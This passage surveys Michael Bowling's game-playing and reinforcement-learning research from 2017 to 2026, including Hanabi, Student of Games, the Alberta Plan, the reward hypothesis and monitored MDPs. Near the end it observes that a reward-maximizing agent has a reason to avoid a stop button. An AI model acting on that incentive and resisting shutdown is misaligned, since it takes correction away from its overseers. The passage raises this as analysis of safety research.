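In July 2017, DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, announced that it would open its first research office outside the UK in Edmonton. Three Alberta professors led the office: Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had been DeepMind's first adviser; Patrick Pilarski, who works on artificial limbs that learn; and Bowling. Adam White, who returned to Canada as an adjunct professor, and six of Bowling's DeepStack co-authors also joined.

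The three leaders kept their professorships. According to Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017), they also stayed with Amii and continued to teach and supervise graduate students. About a dozen Alberta graduates already worked at DeepMind, and some had played important roles in its Atari and Go programs. The new office let researchers join the company without leaving Edmonton.

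### Hanabi and the problem of unfamiliar partners

Bowling's poker research had dealt with two players with opposed interests. At DeepMind he began studying cooperation as well. He told Amii in 2021 that he wanted systems "more aware that they exist in a world with others".

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a new test for AI. Bowling was one of the paper's 15 authors. Two to five players each see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, and they score a point for each card, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a token to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero.

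The team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify every card it needs. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. If someone points out a single red card, the teammate may reasonably conclude that it is ready to play, since there would be little other reason to mention it.

This makes Hanabi unlike two-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy has the same guarantee against any opponent. In Hanabi, how well a strategy does depends on how well it fits the partners' strategies. A team can be stuck in an equilibrium where nobody gives useful hints because nobody pays attention to them.

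Bard and colleagues first tested learners that trained and played with copies of themselves. One was the Bayesian Action Decoder, which Bowling had helped develop and which keeps track of what everyone can infer from each player's actions. It had been tested only with two players, where it averaged 23.9 points, ahead of the best hand-written program at 23.0. With five players, the best learner averaged 16.8 points after 20 billion steps of training, while the best hand-written program averaged 24.9.

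The researchers then paired learners that had trained separately. In the two-player game, learners that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves mostly scored little above zero with one another, because they had developed incompatible conventions. One used colour hints to mean that its teammate could discard the fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play.

None of these learners could adapt to a new partner. The scoring made the failure look more extreme, because a team that lost all its lives got no points for the cards it had already played. The experiment shows that success in self-play, a main test in Bowling's thesis, can be a poor predictor of how well an agent will play with a stranger. It does not show how hard it would be to build a learner that can adapt.

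### Student of Games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, could not handle hidden cards. DeepStack handled them, but its training relied on knowledge specific to poker. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), on which Bowling was corresponding author, combined the two approaches in one algorithm.

To choose a move, Student of Games begins with a small tree containing the current situation and what could immediately follow. It then alternates between running CFR on the tree and extending it along promising lines of play. As in DeepStack, a neural network estimates the value of positions at the tree's edge. The network learns from games the program plays against itself and from further searches of situations that came up in earlier searches.

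Schmid and colleagues proved an upper bound on the program's exploitability. Like DeepStack's bound, it shrinks with more search and a more accurate network. If the network's values were perfect, the program's play would converge to an equilibrium.

In chess, the program was stronger than Stockfish 8 running on four processor threads with one second to search. In Go, it reached at least the level of a top amateur but won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero. The researchers suspected that AlphaZero's search is more efficient in games where nothing is hidden.

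In no-limit hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per game, a small but statistically significant margin over 3.1 million games. It also won 55% of its games against the best existing program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive around London and see the fugitive's position only on certain turns. Student of Games used 400 simulations per search, compared with its opponent's 10 million.

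Student of Games covered more kinds of game than its predecessors, but only games between two opposed sides, so it did not address Hanabi's problem of working with a partner whose conventions are unknown. It also had to consider every possible set of private information separately, which takes too much computation in some games. For poker, the researchers still had to reduce about 20,000 possible actions to four or five.

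### The office closes

On 24 January 2023, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* reported, citing an internal memo, that DeepMind would close the Edmonton office. Engineers and researchers could move to another office, while some support staff would lose their jobs. Days earlier, Google had announced about 12,000 job cuts.

DeepMind said it was closing the office because Edmonton was the only international site that the company managed itself, which made it "far more resource-intensive to operate" (quoted in Global News' *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton*, 2023). The Montreal and Toronto offices were in Google buildings and stayed open.

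Snyder and Hemmadi (2023) suggested another motive in *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*, an article in The Logic. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before, and Google urgently wanted products based on large language models, which were not a focus in Edmonton. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, thought this was possible but stressed that he was speculating from outside. The company did not give this as a reason.

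Sutton wrote on Twitter that he, Bowling and Pilarski would "stay in Alberta", but did not say whether they would keep working for DeepMind. He added that he was more focused than ever on the Alberta Plan, a research agenda the three had published the previous August. None of the three responded to The Logic's request for comment.

### Appointments, honours and teaching

Bowling was already part of Amii when the DeepMind office opened in 2017. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research appointment, through Amii. CIFAR (2018), the Canadian research organization that runs the programme, announced the first 29 chairs in December 2018. Bowling received his first appointment between then and January 2021, and CIFAR lists a new term for him from 2021.

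The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected him a fellow in 2021. The University of Alberta's *Mike Bowling elected as a Fellow* (2021) cites his contributions to machine learning and to the theory and practice of game playing. According to Amii's *Michael Bowling Named AAAI Fellow* (2021), he was the sixth Amii researcher to receive the honour and had supervised more than 30 early-career researchers.

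His awards from the university include a departmental research award (2010), the Faculty of Science's awards for research and for innovation in teaching (both 2014), and a faculty research fellowship (2017–2022). In 2011 he received an honourable mention for the Alan Blizzard Award, from Canada's Society for Teaching and Learning in Higher Education.

Bowling also teaches game design. The University of Alberta lists two of his courses, both built around teamwork. In one, students study the elements of tabletop games, sports, live-action games and computer games. In the other, each team develops a complete computer game for release.

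## Reward, continual learning and views on AI risk, 2022 to 2026

### The Alberta Plan

DeepStack and DQN learned during a training period, and their designers then tested the trained systems. In August 2022, while they still led DeepMind's Edmonton office, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski proposed working towards agents that never stop learning. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* described the proposal as a plan for the next five to ten years.

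Their agent receives an observation and a reward at every time step, and tries to maximize its total reward over time. The observation never gives complete information about the world, so the agent's perception component condenses past observations into a summary called the state. Policies choose actions from the state, and value functions estimate future reward. A model of the world predicts the next state and reward, which lets the agent plan by simulating actions. All four parts learn on every step, and planning runs in the background so that it never delays an action.

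The agent learns only from its own experience. The plan gives low priority to special training sets, human labels and designers' knowledge of a problem, because these typically do not scale with computing power.

Each of the twelve steps first addresses a difficulty in the simplest setting where it arises, then moves to harder ones. In the first step, a program predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed inputs while the correct weights slowly drift. An expert normally picks one learning rate for the whole program, but the plan calls for an algorithm that finds a separate rate for each input, high for inputs that matter and low for those that don't. In the second step, the algorithm must also create new inputs and decide which old ones to discard.

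Steps three to six extend this to predicting sequences of events and choosing actions in tasks that never end. The next three add planning and a first complete prototype. In step ten, the agent sets itself subtasks, learns how to achieve each one and what happens when it does, then plans with these larger units instead of single actions. In step eleven, called Oak, the agent replaces subtasks that turn out to be useless. In the last step, the agent helps a person or another program make better decisions. The three researchers expected to revise the plan, especially its final steps.

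None of the steps concerns safety. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that every powerful technology has "the potential for abuse" but wrote, without giving an argument, that they were convinced more complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world".

The plan also contains no forecast of when human-like AI will arrive. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) reports Sutton's own estimate of a one-in-four chance by 2030. Sutton has since pursued the research through Openmind, a non-profit, and Oak Lab. He announced Openmind in Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) and discussed Oak Lab in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

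### When a reward can express a goal

The Alberta Plan assumes that a single number can represent whatever an agent is supposed to achieve. Sutton had stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received number, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers.

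They described a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because the results of actions are uncertain, the preferences have to rank gambles between histories as well as the histories themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had given four axioms for rational preferences of this kind:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
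- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each history has a utility such that preferred gambles have higher expected utility. But a utility can depend on everything that has happened so far, while a reward in the usual sense depends only on the latest observation and action.

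Bowling and colleagues closed this gap with a fifth axiom, about time. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the gamble A with that step added at the front. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Adding the same step before two possible futures can therefore shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it.

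The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The axioms lead to a reward once the utility of an empty history is set to zero and r(t) is defined as the utility of step t on its own. Replacing B with the empty history in the first equation then gives the second. Applying the second equation repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is the discounted sum that reinforcement learning maximizes, except that the discount can differ from step to step.

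The time axiom rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose a robot should alternate between turning left and turning right, so that the better turn is always the opposite of the last one. A reward based only on the current turn can't express this goal, because it would have to be higher for right than for left and also higher for left than for right. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Bowling's co-authors Abel and Dabney and their colleagues, had used a similar goal as a counterexample. The designer can easily fix the problem by making the reward depend on the previous turn as well.

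### Safety before profit

A goal that violates continuity is harder to repair. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant want its control system to put safety strictly before profit, so that no amount of money justifies any added risk of an accident. They prefer a safe year with a profit (A) to a safe year without one (B), and they prefer B to a year with an accident (C).

Continuity then requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. But the owners prefer B to any gamble that includes a chance of an accident, and a gamble with no such chance is just A, which they prefer to B. Since no gamble is equal to B, no reward function can express the goal.

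A designer could try a very large penalty instead. If B is worth 0, A is worth 1 and C is worth minus one million, a gamble with accident probability q is worth (1 − q) − 1,000,000q, which is positive whenever q is below about one in a million. A system maximizing this reward would accept that risk for one unit of profit, and a risk of about one in a thousand for a thousand units. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never makes it zero.

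In 2020 Csaba Szepesvári, who had written a 2008 planning paper with Sutton and Bowling, criticized the reward hypothesis on related grounds. In many practical problems, an agent must maximize one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. Szepesvári showed that combining the two rewards into a single number generally cannot turn such a problem into an ordinary one.

Bowling and colleagues replied that these constrained goals can violate independence and continuity. For example, suppose the goal is to maximize expected profit while keeping an expected safety score from going negative:

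| Option | Profit | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| Equal chance of A or C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal chance of B or C | 1 | 0.5 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But when each is mixed equally with C, both mixtures satisfy the limit and the one with B earns more, so the preference reverses. The mixture with B meets the limit only because C might have happened. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues suggested that, under a rational goal, what is best after some history should not depend on alternative pasts that never happened.

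The reply accepts Szepesvári's mathematics but disputes whether such preferences should count as rational goals. Someone who thinks a strict safety limit is a reasonable goal can accept the theorem and still conclude that the reward hypothesis is false. The paper settles what a person must believe about goals to accept the hypothesis, as its authors intended.

The theorem does not help anyone choose a good goal. Preferences for a disastrous outcome can satisfy all five axioms as easily as preferences for a good one. The paper's algorithm for constructing a reward from preferences requires someone who can compare gambles consistently. If the designer's preferences cover only what the designer observes, unobserved harm does not affect the reward. The theorem also does not establish whether a learning program will maximize its reward.

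### Caution and hidden rewards

Bowling had already begun to study what an agent should do when it does not know the reward. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021), he and his co-authors trained programs to label handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. An eleventh option, which can be thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the programs pictures of clothing, for which no digit was correct. A program that relied on a single neural network's estimate of the rewards asked for help less than 2% of the time.

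The cautious method used 2,000 networks, trained on the same digits from different starting points. They all learned that asking for help earned 0.25, but their predictions for the other ten options differed when the picture was unfamiliar. The program repeatedly sampled N networks and used CFR to improve its policy against the k that predicted the worst results for that policy. Bowling and K. Chen had introduced this technique in 2012.

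With k = 1 and N = 20, the most cautious setting tested, the program asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters when it worked out a separate policy for each picture. The letters it did not ask about usually looked like digits, as "o" and "s" do. When it had to find one policy for all the pictures, it asked for help on 29% of the clothing pictures. It almost never asked for help on ordinary digits.

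The program had to learn from experience which option was safe, and it failed to do so when the researchers cut the training data to 1% and added some noise to the rewards. In a driving simulation, the program had seen obstacles only in the ditches. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious versions drove more slowly and hit fewer of them.

These were small problems in which the program had an exact model of how its actions would change the world, and only the rewards were uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues wrote that automated safety of this kind should "enhance, not replace, human judgement and safety planning".

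Rewards can also be hidden during learning. A person who gives a robot feedback may leave the room, but the robot's task stays the same. In 2024 Simone Parisi, Bowling and others introduced monitored Markov decision processes to describe this situation. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. The agent's goal still includes the rewards it cannot see, and a hidden reward is not the same as a reward of zero. The agent may be able to influence the monitor. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it must reach and push a button to see rewards.

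Learning agents often explore by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of actions they have rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as they gather evidence. If a reward is never visible, the bonus may not shrink, and the agent can go on trying the action forever. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that instead assumes rewards it has never seen are as low as possible. This assumption alone could make the agent give up too early on rewards that are hard but possible to observe, so a second procedure makes it look for them first.

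Kazemipour's team, which included Bowling, proved the first bound on how much experience such an agent needs. Their algorithm also learned faster than the earlier method in about four dozen tests. Because the algorithm is cautious, the agent avoids an action whose reward is permanently hidden, even though that action might be the best one available.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) moved to a problem with more than 10¹⁸ states, too many to learn about individually. A simulated robot earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for overwatering. It could see its rewards only by asking for monitoring, which lost it 0.2 points each time. A robot that treated hidden rewards as zeros kept asking throughout. One that learned to predict its rewards soon stopped asking and watered the plants almost perfectly.

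Predicting rewards also let robots behave well in places where they could never see a reward. A robot that learns about each state separately can't be guaranteed to do this. But the predictions were sometimes wrong in those places, which made the robots behave badly. To reduce this problem, Mohammedalamen and Bowling used the k-of-N method from the earlier work on caution.

### Learning that never stops

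In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bowling and Elelimy argued that standard practice in reinforcement learning works against continual learning. Researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process and look for a fixed best policy. They judge a policy by its expected total reward and test it in tasks that restart repeatedly. These practices support one another. For example, restarting a task makes it easy to estimate expected reward and natural to look for a fixed policy. Their examples included DeepStack and the Arcade Learning Environment, so the criticism covers Bowling's own best-known work.

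An agent needs to keep learning only if its world is too large or changeable for a fixed policy to be good enough, and such a world does not restart. Bowling and Elelimy therefore assumed almost nothing about the environment, whose next observation may depend on the entire history. They proposed judging agents by how they behave in response to experience instead of by the policy they end up with. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which thanks Bowling for discussions, makes a similar criticism of fixed solutions.

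Their measure of good behaviour is a form of regret, the idea behind GIGA-WoLF and CFR. Take some systematic change to the agent's policy, such as always following one particular policy instead. At each moment t the agent has a history hₜ, and the regret is

(1/T) Σₜ [expected return from hₜ with the change − expected return from hₜ without it].

The returns cover a limited number of future steps, with later rewards discounted. An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of such changes if the regret for each goes to zero over time, meaning that none of the changes would have helped much on average in the situations the agent actually encountered.

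One objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Bowling and Elelimy answered that if the agent acts randomly enough, its actual experience can be reweighted to estimate this. They conceded another objection, that the measure cannot rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. For example, an agent that locks itself in an empty room soon has almost no regret, since nothing it could do there would earn more. The measure shows how well an agent adapts to its circumstances but can miss a mistake that the agent cannot undo.

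The paper proposes a different way for researchers to judge an agent's progress. It keeps the five axioms from the work on the reward hypothesis, so the agent's goal is still to maximize reward. It offers no new algorithm or experiment.

An agent that keeps learning has to remain open to influence from what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls this capacity plasticity and defines it as the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations into its later actions. Empowerment is the flow in the other direction, from actions to later observations. Satinder Singh, whose analysis of gradient learning had been a starting point for WoLF, was a co-author.

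The first result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. An agent and its environment exchange signals, and their roles in the mathematics are symmetric, so the influence one exerts is the influence the other receives. The second result is that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can conflict, because they add up to the total information that its actions and observations share, which is limited.

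If an agent always copies its last observation, its actions depend entirely on the environment and add no information of their own to what it sees next. An agent that acts at random and ignores its observations may influence the world but has no plasticity. Abel and colleagues speculated that a system counts as an agent only if it has some influence and some plasticity. Their results do not show how much of each is best for a particular task.

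### Remarks on AI risk

Bowling has said little in public about the dangers of AI. His most direct remarks are in *The Advance of AI* (Grierson, 2018), an article published on 9 May 2018 in the University of Alberta's magazine, *New Trail*. Asked how people could keep control of an AI system, he answered "Stop button", and added, "You wouldn't build an escalator without a stop button." He said that if a system did something unpredictable, people would turn it off, investigate, fix it and start it again. He limited this argument to systems that might be used in the near future. He said anything beyond that was speculative, though he did not object to speculating.

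He also said that machine-learning researchers had much less "existential fear" than the public. He was more concerned that people would pass their prejudices on to machines without noticing. A program that learned bias from human language might help decide university admissions or mortgage applications. He was less troubled by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of joining Twitter, and compared it to a child repeating things heard in the playground.

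Grierson writes in the article that neither Bowling nor Andrew Ede, who lectures on the history of technology, expected a hostile robot takeover "in our lifetime". This is Grierson's summary of their views, not a quotation from either. The article's criticisms of the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon surpass our own, come from Ede, not Bowling.

A stop button works well for a malfunctioning machine such as an escalator, but it is less reassuring for an agent that maximizes future reward. Being switched off usually means losing that reward, so unless its designers account for this, the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped. Grierson does not report whether Bowling considered this problem.

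Bowling made these remarks more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence of what he thinks about current systems. No later interview with him on the subject has been found. The optimistic sentence in the Alberta Plan is more recent, but he co-wrote the plan with Sutton and Pilarski. His papers on caution show that he takes some safety problems seriously, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

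### Posts in 2026

Bowling remains a professor at the University of Alberta and a fellow of Amii. Amii also lists him as a principal investigator at the university's Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab. In May 2026 CIFAR renewed his Canada CIFAR AI Chair for five years, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*. CIFAR renewed Sutton's and Pilarski's chairs at the same time.

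A CIFAR profile that dates his chair term to 2021 describes Bowling as a research scientist at DeepMind in Edmonton. DeepMind closed that office in 2023, and he lists only Alberta affiliations on his 2025 papers. On the plasticity paper, he lists Amii and the University of Alberta, while all 15 co-authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.
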